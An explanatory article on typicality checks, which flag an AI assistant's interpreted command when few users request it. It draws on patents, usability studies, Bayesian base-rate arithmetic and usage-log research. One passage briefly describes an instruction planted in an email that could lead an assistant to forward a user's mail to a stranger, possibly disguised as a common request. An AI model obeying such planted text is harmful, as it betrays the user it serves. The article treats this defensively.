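# Checking whether an interpreted AI command is something a typical user would request

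## What the check does and where the idea comes from

An AI assistant that takes spoken or written orders in ordinary language has to turn each one into a specific command, called the *interpretation*, before it can act. A *misinterpretation* is an interpretation that differs from what the person meant, whatever the cause. A *typicality check* tests how common an interpretation is among the requests of users in general. If hardly anyone asks for such a thing, the check raises a *flag*, a signal that the command is unusual enough to be questioned, reviewed or stopped.

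People do something similar. A waiter who hears a table of four order forty coffees will ask again because he knows what tables of four tend to order, even though he knows nothing about these guests. In place of that knowledge, a typicality check uses a *population baseline*, the estimated frequencies of requests across all users.

### From utterance to action

Suppose someone says "turn off the hall lights" and the assistant derives the command "turn off all lights". In a home-automation forum thread titled *Google Assistant -- Accidentally Turning Off All Lights*, one owner complains that the assistant occasionally misunderstands a request and switches on more than thirty lights, which wakes the children at night. Another contributor, who uses Amazon's Alexa, renamed "Hall" to "Hallway" because the old name was too close to "all".

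A speech recogniser first turns the sound into text (a typed command skips this stage). An interpreter then maps the text to a formal command, which names an action and fills in details such as the room. It normally produces several candidates and scores each one. In an IBM patent, *Method and system for ensuring robustness in natural language understanding*, Ramaswamy, Jamieson and Kleindienst (2006) give the example "close the message log folder". One component recognises "message log" as the name of a folder, with a score of 0.874, and a second picks the command for closing a folder, with a score of 0.969. The product, 0.847, is higher than the scores of the other fourteen candidates, so this command passes to the next stage.

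The system can now act, ask, offer an alternative or decline. *An Analysis of Dialogue Repair in Virtual Voice Assistants* (2023) lists what commercial assistants do when part of a request is unintelligible. When a user asked to call someone but the name was unintelligible, Siri asked whom to call. When a user asked for the capital of a country and the country's name was unintelligible, Siri ran a web search. When a street name was garbled, Google's assistant offered directions to the user's home. It guessed instead of asking, and the guess looks ordinary because many people want directions home.

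A typicality check runs after the scoring and before the system chooses what to do. It flags an interpretation *c* when *p*(*c*), its share of all requests in the population baseline, falls below a threshold *t*. The baseline can also take account of circumstances. For example, switching off every light is presumably a more common request at eleven at night than at six in the evening. A flag on a correct interpretation is a *false alarm*, and a wrong interpretation that the check does not flag is a *miss*. Raising *t* reduces misses but increases false alarms. How many flags are justified also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all interpretations that are wrong before any check.

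Individually rare requests can together make up a sizeable share of use, and this *long tail* makes *t* harder to choose. In *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024), a month-long study in people's homes, 316 of 414 requests for information were less frequent or unique questions, and the other 98 were frequent questions about entertainment.

The check fails in the hall lights example. Google's standard commands include both "all of the lights" and the lights in a named room, so the misheard command looks as ordinary as the correct one.

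### Where wrong commands come from

How much the check can catch depends on what causes the misinterpretations, and on whether they come out looking strange.

Mishearing may not be the main cause of voice assistant errors. *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* reports that speech the device ignored, caught only in part or transcribed wrongly made up about 22 per cent of the errors in the older adults' homes. The larger problem was working out what the user wanted and then doing it. The mix was different in *VoiceAlign* (2026), where people corrected text by voice. About 27 per cent of their commands failed on an unmodified system, and timeouts caused a third of those failures. Once a software layer reworded the commands to suit the system, 13.7 per cent failed, and misrecognised speech caused 76.5 per cent of the remaining failures. A typicality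 check cannot catch timeouts, because they produce no interpretation to compare.

A typicality check can easily catch a misheard command that comes out as nonsense. But an interpreter chooses from a limited set of actions, so its errors tend to look like familiar commands. *A Design Study on Voice-based Interaction for Immersive Network Visualization and Analysis* (2026) describes a voice interface that occasionally forced underspecified or oddly phrased commands into the nearest available action. Near the limits of what the interface could do, some queries ran without error and gave results that a user could take for correct. Such errors are about the hardest for a typicality check to catch, because it examines only the interpreted command, which may be common even when the user wanted something rare.

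The check also helps little when a command is ambiguous. In the forum thread *Alexa/Echo skills issue?*, the user jw0ng02 describes having a room called "Nursery" in both the heating app and the lighting app. One evening the usual request to turn off the nursery light turned off the heating instead. Both requests are common enough that neither would stand out as unusual. In another thread, *Google Home/Assistant Help*, a parent reports that when the children say "turn on my lamp", Google's assistant turns on every lamp in the house, while Alexa asks which one they want. Asking solves the problem there, and the system can do it whenever several devices match, without data on how common each command is.

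The check is more likely to catch slips by the user. When a person asks for a seven-hour egg timer, the system may transcribe every word correctly. Nothing in the sound or grammar reveals the mistake, but a count of the egg timers people set would show that seven hours is unusual. The check misses slips that produce another common request, such as seven minutes instead of six.

Finally, the words may not come from the user. One contributor to the Google Assistant thread had a smart speaker in a room with no smart devices, where "lights on" meant every light and switch in the house. The speaker had picked up a command from the room next door. Written instructions can also come from someone else, such as the sender of an email that the assistant is summarising. Overheard household speech will usually look normal to the check. A planted instruction to forward all the user's mail to a stranger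 will look odd, unless its writer has learned to disguise it as a common request.

### Four neighbouring tests

Several other tests can also run between interpreting a command and acting on it, and they are easily confused with a typicality check. These tests can disagree about the same command. Take "turn off all lights" again, and suppose the speaker has never switched off the whole house by voice before and the speaker's partner is on the stairs.

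| Test | What it compares | Result for "turn off all lights" |
|---|---|---|
| Typicality check | The interpretation with the requests of users in general | Pass: it is a standard command |
| Personalised check | The interpretation with this user's own habits | Flag: this user has never asked for it |
| Instruction-match check | The planned action with what this user asked in this session | Pass, if the test relies on the faulty transcript |
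| Interpreter's confidence score | The interpretation with the input and with rival readings | Pass, if "all" scored well above "hall" |
| Test for harm | The likely effects of the action with a limit on damage | Flag: someone is on the stairs in the dark |

The instruction-match check tests whether the action follows from the request, however common or rare the request is. If it relies only on the transcribed request, it will miss the mishearing here. But if the speaker had just said that the hall was too bright, the check could use that remark to catch the error.

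The confidence score is the measure designers most often have available, because the interpreter already produces it. It measures how well an interpretation fits the input, not how many people would want what is being requested. A clear request for something bizarre can therefore score higher than a mumbled request for the weather. Rarity also doesn't measure harm. For example, turning off the heating is a common command, but it can be dangerous in a cold enough house.

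### Two early designs from IBM

The idea of a separate test between interpretation and execution dates back to at least September 1999, when Ramaswamy and colleagues filed a patent that was granted in March 2006. Their patent adds a "robustness checker", which decides whether the interpreter's top-ranked command resembles the commands the interpreter gets right or the ones it gets wrong.

To build the check, the designers start with the sentences used to train the interpreter, paired with their correct formal commands. Some sentences have no correct command because they break off ("do I have any uh err") or have nothing to do with the application ("it is a nice day"). The designers pair these with a special command, "do_nothing", so the interpreter can learn when to take no action. When the result is "do_nothing", the system stays idle or asks the user for more information.

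Every training sentence then goes through the interpreter. If the interpreter's first choice is correct, the sentence joins the accept corpus; otherwise it joins the reject corpus. For each sentence, the software computes a list of numbers called the feature vector *v*. The vector contains the scores of the candidate readings and a measure of how prominent "do_nothing" is among them. It also contains the number of candidates that have the same action as the top one, and the number of details in the command that are missing from the sentence. The accept model consists of the mean of these vectors over the accept corpus, their covariance matrix (which records how the features vary together) and the number of sentences. The reject model summarises the reject corpus in the same way.

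For a new input, the checker accepts the command if

*P*(*A*) · *P*(*v*|*A*) > *P*(*R*) · *P*(*v*|*R*).

Here *P*(*A*) and *P*(*R*) are the shares of training sentences in the accept and reject corpora, and *P*(*v*|*A*) and *P*(*v*|*R*) express how probable the new vector is under each model. If there are 900 accepted sentences and 100 rejected ones, the checker rejects a command only if its vector is at least nine times as probable under the reject model. A user who finds that the system rejects too many commands can raise *P*(*A*), and setting *P*(*R*) to zero makes it accept every command. The patent also covers a version with no reject model, in which the designer finds a fixed threshold by trial and error, and one with several models for different kinds of mistake, such as a wrong action or a right action with wrong details.

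*P*(*R*) serves as the base rate here, and it is probably too low, since an interpreter tends to do better on the sentences it learned from than on new ones. More importantly, *v* doesn't include how many people ever ask for the command. A strange request passes if its scores are good, and so does a misheard "turn off all lights". The robustness checker therefore isn't a typicality check, though it has most of the parts of one: a stored model of acceptable commands, a comparison, an adjustable threshold and a safe fallback. A typicality check would use these parts with data on how often people make each request.

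The design doesn't account for the harm a mistake could cause. A second IBM patent, filed in 2005, focuses on that harm: *Systems and methods for predicting consequences of misinterpretation of user commands* (Chaar, Kanevsky and colleagues, 2008). In one example, a driver says "open a window" and the car interprets it as "stop the car". In the main procedure, the system first compares its confidence in the best interpretation with its confidence in the others. If the best one is clearly ahead, the system executes it. Otherwise, the system lists the possible consequences of each interpretation, such as a skid or a collision from behind, and assesses them using sensor data on speed, road surface and traffic. Stopping a slow car on a dry road with nobody behind may count as harmless. A bank could apply the same reasoning to an ambiguous transfer request, treating a transfer between the customer's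 own accounts as acceptable but a large one to somebody else as unacceptable.

If the likely consequences are bad, the system can ask for confirmation, suggest other interpretations, issue a warning or reject the command. In extreme cases, it can reject the command even after the user has confirmed it. It can also carry out the command but limit the damage, for example by sending an email with a note that it may have reached the wrong address. If the consequences are harmless, the system may still run the speech through a slower and more accurate recogniser before it acts.

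The order of these steps matters because the system checks confidence first. If it misreads a command confidently, it never evaluates the consequences, and it turns off the lights over the stairs. The patent's first legal claim is broader and leaves out the ambiguity test, so it would cover a system that evaluates consequences every time. Both patents describe designs, and neither gives figures for how many misinterpretations the system caught or how many good commands it delayed.

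### Do what I mean, and check

Another precursor corrected programmers' typing errors. The Interlisp-D Reference Manual's *DWIM* chapter describes a facility, short for "Do What I Mean", in a programming environment for the language Lisp. When the user types a function name that does not exist, DWIM searches a list of functions that this particular user, rather than users in general, often uses and picks the closest match, so that PRETTYPRNT becomes PRETTYPRINT. In TRUSTING mode it makes most corrections immediately and reports them. In CAUTIOUS mode it asks first, but it makes most corrections anyway if the user does not answer within a set time.

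The manual argues that a wrong correction does no harm, since an error had already interrupted the work and the user can undo the change. It makes an exception for a correction that starts something destructive, but reports no such case so far. The Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, describes one in its entry *DWIM*. Warren Teitelman, who wrote DWIM, had added a similar feature to the command interpreter at Xerox PARC, a research centre. A colleague typed "delete *$" to remove backup files, whose names ended in a dollar sign. There were none, so the software interpreted the command as "delete *" and began to delete every file on the disk. He stopped it after about half a dozen files. A test for harm should have caught that reading, and a typicality check might have, depending on how often people at the centre cleared out whole disks.

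Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* treats the old command as a small version of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. People give machines ambiguous or mistaken instructions and want the machines to act on the intended meaning. *Corrigibility or DWIM is an attractive primary goal for AGI*, a post on an alignment forum, proposes the same for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. Its main goal would be to do what a particular person means by their instructions. A comment below the post explains how this proposal, also called "do what I mean and check", would work. The AI infers the meaning from its knowledge of human language, then checks with the person if the expected consequences exceed a threshold the person has set or if it has conflicting readings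 of the instruction.

Because of that "or", an AI following "do what I mean and check" asks when the stakes are high, even if it is confident in its reading. In the main procedure of Chaar and colleagues, a command must be ambiguous before its consequences count. The comment allows the AI to learn a person's likely intentions over time, but advises against loosening the criteria for checking by very much. The rule does not depend on how common a request is. Its weakness is that the AI both interprets the command and estimates the consequences, so an AI that misunderstands what people mean may also misjudge when to ask. A count of what other users request is at least separate evidence.

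Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, suggests that a model of human wishes may be less likely to fail if it only flags plans produced by another method, rather than originating them. A typicality check is limited to flagging by design. The entry also warns that people stop paying attention to what they are confirming when the system is nearly always right, which is a danger for any confirmation step. The closest theoretical idea to the check is probably the "conservative concept boundary" in Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*. Given some examples of burritos, the AI should draw a simple boundary around them that includes as little else as possible, so that the next thing it makes is a burrito. A typicality check draws a similar boundary around past requests.

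Most of the evidence on typicality checks comes from tests of similar methods, and little of it from direct trials on misinterpreted commands. One small experiment, in *Machines Having Other Ideas than Ours?* by Ge, Rzepka and Araki, comes close to a direct trial. Their program takes a short Japanese sentence about an action in a place and uses frequencies on the web to label it natural or unnatural. If the place seems wrong, the program suggests up to three likelier ones. The 34 test sentences included garbled ones, such as eating water, because failed voice recognition might produce similar input. Ten judges rated the accuracy of the labels from 0 to 5. The ratings averaged 66.4 per cent of the maximum for whole sentences, 85 per cent for an action with its object and 57 per cent for an action with its place.

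The judges often disagreed. One gave the label "natural" for buying fruit a 0 and another gave it a 5. Ge and colleagues attribute the low marks largely to such differences, and note that people's ideas of what is natural in a given place vary with their background. Because the judges rated only labels, the experiment doesn't show how many misheard commands the program would have stopped. The frequencies also came from what people write on the web, which may not match what they ask a machine to do.

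## When an unusual interpretation is probably a wrong one

A flag on an unusual command is evidence of a mistake only if the interpreter's mistakes are unusual more often than its correct interpretations are. The larger the difference, the stronger the evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate how likely a flagged command is to be wrong.

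### Rarity matters only through a ratio

Let *b* be the base rate, and suppose the check flags a share *h* of the wrong interpretations and a share *f* of the correct ones. Then *b* · *h* of all interpretations are both wrong and flagged, while (1 − *b*) · *f* are correct and flagged. The probability that a flagged interpretation is wrong is therefore

*P*(wrong|flag) = *b* · *h* / (*b* · *h* + (1 − *b*) · *f*).

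The same result is easier to read as odds, the chance that the interpretation is wrong divided by the chance that it is correct:

*P*(wrong|flag) / *P*(correct|flag) = *b*/(1 − *b*) · *h*/*f*.

The first factor is the odds of a mistake before the check runs, so the check contributes only *h*/*f*. When *h* equals *f*, a flag does not change the odds. When *h* is smaller than *f*, a flag makes the interpretation more likely to be right. *h* could be smaller if the interpreter falls back on popular commands whenever it is unsure, as Google's assistant did when it responded to a garbled street name with directions home.

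The same reasoning works for a single command *c*. Let *r*(*c*) be the share of correct interpretations that are *c*, and *q*(*c*) the share of wrong interpretations that come out as *c*. The odds that this command is wrong are *b*/(1 − *b*) · *q*(*c*)/*r*(*c*). A population baseline gives an estimate of *r*(*c*) and no information about *q*(*c*). Some invented figures, with a base rate of 2 per cent, show how much that leaves out:

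| Command | Share of correct interpretations, *r* | Share of wrong interpretations, *q* | *q*/*r* | Chance that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set an egg timer for seven hours | 0.001% | 0.1% | 100 | 67% |
| Heat the greenhouse to 31 degrees | 0.001% | 0.0001% | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| Turn off all lights | 4% | 8% | 2 | 3.9% |

The egg timer and greenhouse commands are equally rare, so a typicality check would treat them alike. But the egg timer command is more likely to be wrong, because people often say "hours" when they mean "minutes", while other requests are rarely mistaken for the greenhouse command. "Turn off all lights" passes the check even though it is about twice as likely to be wrong as the average command.

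*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about a wider family of methods. Out-of-distribution detection tries to spot inputs from a different source than a model's training data, such as a photo of an aeroplane given to a classifier of cats and dogs. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an input *x* is foreign in this sense depends on the ratio *p*(*x*|foreign)/*p*(*x*), which generally can't be inferred from *p*(*x*) alone.

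Their simplest example has familiar inputs on a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign inputs on one centred on 2. The most accurate model of the familiar inputs is the curve centred on 0, which flags extreme values on both sides, but almost all the foreign inputs lie to the right. A deliberately wrong model, centred far to the left, separates the two groups better because its probabilities fall steadily from left to right. Similarly, an egg timer designer who knows that slips turn minutes into hours should flag very long timers and leave very short ones alone, even if both are equally rare.

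### When most commands are right

Suppose a hypothetical assistant handles 10,000 commands and misinterprets 2 per cent of them. Its typicality check flags 120 of the 200 misinterpreted commands (60 per cent) and 490 of the 9,800 correctly interpreted ones (5 per cent). Only 19.7 per cent of the 610 flags are correct, although the check is twelve times as likely to flag a misinterpreted command as a correctly interpreted one. The 9,390 unflagged commands still include 80 mistakes, or 0.85 per cent.

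The result changes sharply if the interpreter is better or worse and the check stays the same:

| Base rate | Wrong commands flagged | Correct commands flagged | Share of flags that are true | Share of unflagged commands that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 of 1,000 | 450 of 9,000 | 57.1% | 4.5% |
| 2% | 120 of 200 | 490 of 9,800 | 19.7% | 0.85% |
| 0.2% | 12 of 20 | 499 of 9,980 | 2.3% | 0.08% |

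A base rate of 10 per cent is plausible. Even with its rewording layer, VoiceAlign failed on about one command in ten because of misrecognised speech. As interpreters improve, however, a growing share of the flags are false alarms. If an assistant gets 0.2 per cent of commands wrong, returning to 19.7 per cent true flags would require the check to flag about 0.5 per cent of correct commands instead of 5 per cent, while still catching 60 per cent of the wrong ones.

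The best-known version of this argument comes from computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies it to software that raises an alarm when activity on a computer system looks like an attack. Axelsson imagined a site with a couple of dozen users that logs a million records a day. It suffers two attacks a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 belong to an attack. Even if the detector catches every attack, only about 2 per cent of its alarms are true when its false-alarm rate is 1 in 1,000. For two thirds to be true, the rate has to be around 1 in 100,000. Catching 70 per cent of attacks instead of all of them matters much less, since at that lower false-alarm rate it reduces the share of true alarms from two thirds to 58 per cent.

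Axelsson then compared published test results with this requirement. Some detectors that look for signatures of known attacks came close to meeting it. The anomaly detectors, which flag whatever is unusual, had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high, though he found only one theoretically sound report on them. He also drew on studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false. He acknowledged that his attack frequencies were assumptions and that nobody had run such experiments on security staff.

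Mistakes by an assistant are far more common than security attacks, so a smaller share of a typicality check's flags should be false. False alarms may also be easier to tolerate, because a user can answer a question in a second or two while a security officer has to investigate. Even so, in the invented example with 2 per cent wrong commands, four flags in five are false, and users could soon start saying yes without listening. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out a similar problem in security, where acting on every signal is costly when attackers are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

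### When a question is worth asking

Whether to act on a flag depends on costs as well as probabilities. Let *e* be the probability that an interpretation is wrong, *L* the cost of carrying out a wrong command and *k* the cost of asking the user. Assume that a question settles the matter: the user answers correctly, the system understands the answer, and the right command follows. Acting at once then costs *e* · *L* on average, and asking costs *k* every time. The system should ask when *e* · *L* is greater than *k*, or

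*e* > *k*/*L*.

In the example where 2 per cent of commands are wrong, suppose acting on a wrong command is a hundred times as bad as asking a question. The threshold for asking is then 1 per cent, so the system should ask about the flagged commands (19.7 per cent wrong) but not the rest (0.85 per cent wrong). If acting on a wrong command is only four times as bad as asking, the threshold is 25 per cent and the system should not ask about any of them.

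If a wrong act is as bad as 100 questions, the total harm, measured in questions, is 20,000 when the system never asks, 10,000 when it always asks and 8,610 when it asks only about flagged commands. If a wrong act is only as bad as 4 questions, the total is 800 when the system never asks and 930 when it asks about flagged commands, so the check does more harm than good. This check is useful only when a wrong act is between about 5 and 117 times as bad as a question. Below that range the system should never ask, and above it the system should ask every time.

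A check can be worthwhile even when most of its flags are false alarms. If 0.2 per cent of commands are wrong, about 98 per cent of the flags are false alarms. But if asking a question counts as 1 unit of harm and carrying out a wrong command counts as 100, asking about the flagged commands still lowers the total harm from 2,000 to 1,311, provided people keep paying attention to the questions.

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, derived a more general rule for when software should act or ask. His example, LookOut, read a user's email in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. He assigned values to acting, asking, and doing nothing, both for when the user wants the service and for when the user doesn't. The average value of each option is a straight line when plotted against the probability that the user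 wants the service, and the lines cross at two thresholds. LookOut does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

The rule *e* > *k*/*L* is a simple case of the upper threshold. In general, the software should ask instead of acting when the probability of error exceeds *a*/(*a* + *g*), where *a* is the loss from a needless question and *g* is the net loss avoided by asking when the command is wrong. If asking always causes a loss of *k* and always prevents the loss *L* from a wrong command, then *a* = *k* and *g* = *L* − *k*, so the threshold is *k*/*L*.

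The harm that an action or a question can do depends on the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the software should need a higher probability of being right before it acts. LookOut let users enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly. A home assistant could similarly treat a spoken question as more harmful at night, when it might wake someone.

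Sattar and Dudek, in *Reducing Uncertainty in Human-Robot Interaction*, built a related rule into an underwater robot that takes commands from a diver. The robot simulates the requested task and adds up measures such as the total distance, the time needed and the farthest distance from the diver. It combines this total with its uncertainty about the command and asks for confirmation if the result is too high. A task with a low total can go ahead even when the robot is unsure. In pool and lake trials, the robot asked when the rule required it and carried out tasks with low totals immediately. Unlike the main procedure of Chaar and colleagues, this method calculates the total however confident the robot is.

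Asking the user a question often doesn't settle what they meant. *Harnessing Models of Users' Goals to Mediate Clarification Dialog* (Horvitz and Paek, 2001) describes DeepListener, a system designed for cases where the answer may be misheard too. In one session, a user sat about four feet from a laptop microphone in a noisy room and answered an offer of help with "ummm" and then "okay". The system recognized this with low confidence and asked for a repeat. The user said "yes", again recognized with low confidence, but the two answers together were enough for the system to go ahead. DeepListener also models the user's frustration, which grows with every extra turn. If the conversation makes no progress, the system describes the problem and may suggest adjusting the microphone.

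If a question catches only a share *s* of the mistakes, the rule becomes *e* > *k*/(*s* · *L*). When *k*/*L* is 1/100, questions that catch half the mistakes raise the threshold from 1 to 2 per cent. If 2.3 per cent of flags are true, they would only just justify a question. If users say yes to everything, *s* is zero and asking is never worthwhile.

### Counting the same frequencies twice

Many interpreters already take account of how common each command is. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a command given the sound is proportional to

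*P*(sound|*c*) · *p*(*c*),

where *p*(*c*) is the command's share of requests. If an interpreter uses the population baseline for *p*(*c*), its result already reflects the command's rarity, and a typicality check based on the same baseline would count that rarity a second time.

Suppose "turn off the hall lights" makes up 1 per cent of requests and "turn off all lights" 4 per cent, and the sound is six times as likely if the user said "hall" as if they said "all". The odds for "hall" are 6 × 1 to 1 × 4, which makes it 60 per cent likely. A check then flags "hall" as the rarer command. If the designer treats the flag as new evidence and multiplies by the frequencies again, the odds become 6 × 1 to 1 × 16. "Hall" drops to 27 per cent, and the system picks "all" even though "hall" is more likely.

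The underwater robot's interpreter already takes into account how common a command is, because Sattar and Dudek trained it on commonly used programs. DeepListener starts with the probability that the user wants the service, based on the user's activity, and then adds the evidence from speech. A separate frequency test that used the same information would add little to either system.

Checking whether a command is typical can help if the interpreter ignores how common each command is, or if its frequencies are out of date or don't account for the time of day. It can also help when the correct command is missing from the interpreter's list of candidates, because the interpreter may then assign high confidence to the best of several wrong readings. The check can also help with user slips such as the seven-hour egg timer, because the interpreter doesn't check whether the user meant what they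 said.

### Why a low probability proves little

A fixed threshold on *p*(*c*) would mostly flag requests that are detailed, even if they are ordinary. Suppose one request in ten sets an alarm, one alarm in a hundred is for 6.50, one in seven is for a Thursday and one in five hundred has the label "bins". If these details are independent, "set an alarm for 6.50 on Thursday called bins" accounts for only about one request in 3.5 million, though nothing about it is strange. Any long, specific request is improbable because it has so many equally ordinary alternatives.

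A better measure is the *tail score*, the share of baseline requests that are no more probable than this one:

*T*(*c*) = the sum of *p*(*c*′) over all commands *c*′ with *p*(*c*′) ≤ *p*(*c*).

A low tail score means nearly all requests are more common than this one. The alarm for the bins gets a high score if a large share of requests are just as detailed.

The following table gives invented frequencies for a home with five commands, first over the whole day and then at eleven at night.

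| Command | Share, whole day | Tail score, whole day | Share at 11 p.m. | Tail score at 11 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the lights | 50% | 100% | 4.5% | 5% |
| Turn off the lights | 30% | 50% | 55% | 100% |
| Set the heating | 15% | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Lock the front door | 4% | 5% | 30% | 45% |
| Open the garage door | 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

For "lock the front door", the whole-day score is its own 4 per cent plus the 1 per cent for the garage door, or 5 per cent in total. A check that flags scores of 5 per cent or less would therefore question both door commands if it used the whole-day figures. If it used the figures for eleven at night, it would accept the request to lock up but question "turn on the lights", the most common command of the day. Someone who gets up for a glass of water would then have to answer a question in the dark, when a wrong act would do little harm.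 Using the time of day also means estimating many more frequencies from the same data.

The tail score lets a designer choose the false-alarm rate. Commands with scores of 5 per cent or less account for at most 5 per cent of baseline requests, so if correct interpretations follow the baseline, flagging these commands will flag at most 5 per cent of correct interpretations. That rate is an average across users, and people with unusual needs will be flagged more often. The threshold does not determine *h*, the share of wrong commands that the check catches.

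The score is also less useful when many requests are rare. About 76 per cent of the older adults' requests for information were uncommon. If nearly all of those were one-offs, each would have a tail score of roughly 76 per cent. A garbled question that nobody had ever asked would then look as normal as a sensible new one, and no reasonable threshold would catch it.

### Typical sets and their critics

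The distinction between probability and typicality became prominent in research on generative models, which learn to produce new examples that resemble their training data. One model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to its own training photographs, although researchers had expected such models to give unfamiliar images low probabilities.

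*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed an explanation that a biased coin can illustrate. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads. That sequence is about eleven million times as probable as any particular sequence with sixty heads. But there are so many sequences with around sixty heads that in practice one of them always turns up. Similarly, one of the image models assigned its highest probability density to an all-black image, but nobody ever saw it produce one.

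Information theory has a name for the results that do turn up, the *typical set*. The measure is surprisal, −log *p*(*x*), which is large for improbable inputs. Its long-run average is the entropy, *H*. A batch of *M* inputs is typical if its average surprisal is within a small distance *ε* of *H*:

|(1/*M*) · Σ −log *p*(*x*ᵢ) − *H*| ≤ *ε*.

A batch can therefore fail for being too probable as well as too improbable. Nalisnick and colleagues estimated *H* from the training images and set *ε* by repeatedly drawing batches from other familiar images. For the model trained on animals and vehicles, the test flagged 42 per cent of pairs of house-number images and all batches of ten, with about 1 per cent false alarms. It flagged only about 20 per cent of batches from a broader collection that overlapped with the training data, even with 150 images in each batch. For a model trained on faces, the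 surprisal of photographs from other collections was so close to that of new faces that no threshold could reliably separate them.

The test is weakest on single commands, which are what an assistant usually has to judge. The two-sided rule also makes little sense for a short list of commands. In the home with five commands, the whole-day entropy is about 1.7 bits and the surprisal of "turn on the lights" is 1 bit. If *ε* is half a bit, the test would flag that command as too common and accept only "turn off the lights". The one-sided tail score avoids this problem. A two-sided test could still be useful for a run of commands, such as when a television triggers "turn on the lights" forty times in an evening.

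Later work disputed the explanation. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) extends the typical-set test but reports that some models' densities for unfamiliar images can be inaccurate, so the fault may lie in the models. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) attributes the failures to the models' inaccurate estimates. *Resultant* (2024) still treats the cause as unresolved. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) notes that a typicality-based score performs well on several benchmarks despite the criticism. The method can evidently work on some images even if its theory is wrong.

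Zhang and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee results better than chance without assumptions about which foreign inputs matter. For example, mistakes could be spread over commands in the same proportions as correct requests. Any check would then flag both equally often, making *h* equal to *f*.

Another problem would remain even with better estimates. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that the density of continuous data, such as images, depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. Changing the coordinates stretches some regions and squeezes others, and a suitable change can make the density equal everywhere. Neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can then tell any points apart.

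Commands are discrete, and renaming them does not change their frequencies, but grouping them differently has a similar effect. Suppose the designer of the five-command home splits "set the heating" into thirty temperatures, each with 0.5 per cent of requests. The garage door, still at 1 per cent, is now more common than any single temperature, so its whole-day tail score rises from 1 to 16 per cent. Each temperature scores 15 per cent, the lowest in the home. With a threshold of 5 per cent, the check no longer flags anything, although the household is making the same requests.

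## Building a baseline of common requests from usage logs

Anyone building a population baseline has to decide what counts as the same request before counting anything. For example, splitting "set the heating" into thirty temperatures can make each one rarer than opening the garage door, even though nobody's habits have changed. The counts come from usage logs, which are an operator's records of what people typed or said and what its system did in response. Companies seldom release their logs, but several have published summaries.

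### What the usage studies found

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analysed use of OpenAI's chatbot, which had 700 million users by July 2025. Anthropic's Economic Index series covers its assistant Claude, and includes a March edition (Anthropic, 2026) and a June edition (Anthropic, 2026) that introduced a new way of sorting conversations. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) examined Comet, Perplexity's web browser, which has a built-in agent that can send emails, edit documents and buy things.

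| Product | Sample | Sorting method | Largest categories | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (Chatterji and colleagues) | One message from each of about 1.1 million conversations, May 2024 to June 2025 | Language models label the topic, the purpose and the type of interaction | Practical guidance, seeking information and writing: nearly 80% together | Business and education accounts, under-18s, logged-out users, banned accounts, deleted chats, users who opted out of model training |
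| Claude, March edition (Anthropic) | 1 million conversations from the Claude.ai website and the interface for developers, 5 to 12 February 2026 | Match with a catalogue of job tasks | Computing and mathematical tasks: 35% on Claude.ai | Developer traffic that reaches Claude through other companies |
| Claude, June edition (Anthropic) | Continuous sample of chats and longer "Cowork" tasks, including April and May 2026 | More than 30 types of output | Explanations 17%, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11% | Developer traffic and the coding agent Claude Code |
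| Comet's agent (Yang and colleagues) | All agent queries from 100,000 users, 9 July to 22 October 2025 | 90 tasks, grouped into topics and subtopics | Productivity 36%, learning 21%, media 16%, shopping 10% | Business and government accounts, logged-out users, deleted accounts, private browsing, users who opted out of model training |

How concentrated usage looks depends on how broad the categories are. Three topics cover nearly 80 per cent of ChatGPT messages, and ten of Perplexity's 90 tasks cover 55 per cent of agent queries. Anthropic uses O*NET, a much finer catalogue with thousands of job tasks. The ten most common of these covered only 19 per cent of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026, down from 24 per cent three months earlier. A typicality check judges exact commands, which are finer still, so its baseline will probably have a long tail of rare requests.

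A baseline also depends on the product. Programming accounted for 4.2 per cent of ChatGPT messages but 33 per cent of work-related conversations in an earlier study of Claude. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the difference partly to different kinds of users, so a baseline from one assistant could badly misjudge requests to the other. Even within one company, the published figures cover only some users. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the ChatGPT figures to September 2026 but leaves out company accounts and the coding agent Codex, so it probably under-represents business and technical use. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and Rakholia, 2026) covers some of this missing use with more than 17 million messages from over 1,500 organisations, and reports a wide mix of writing, technical work, communication and summarising.

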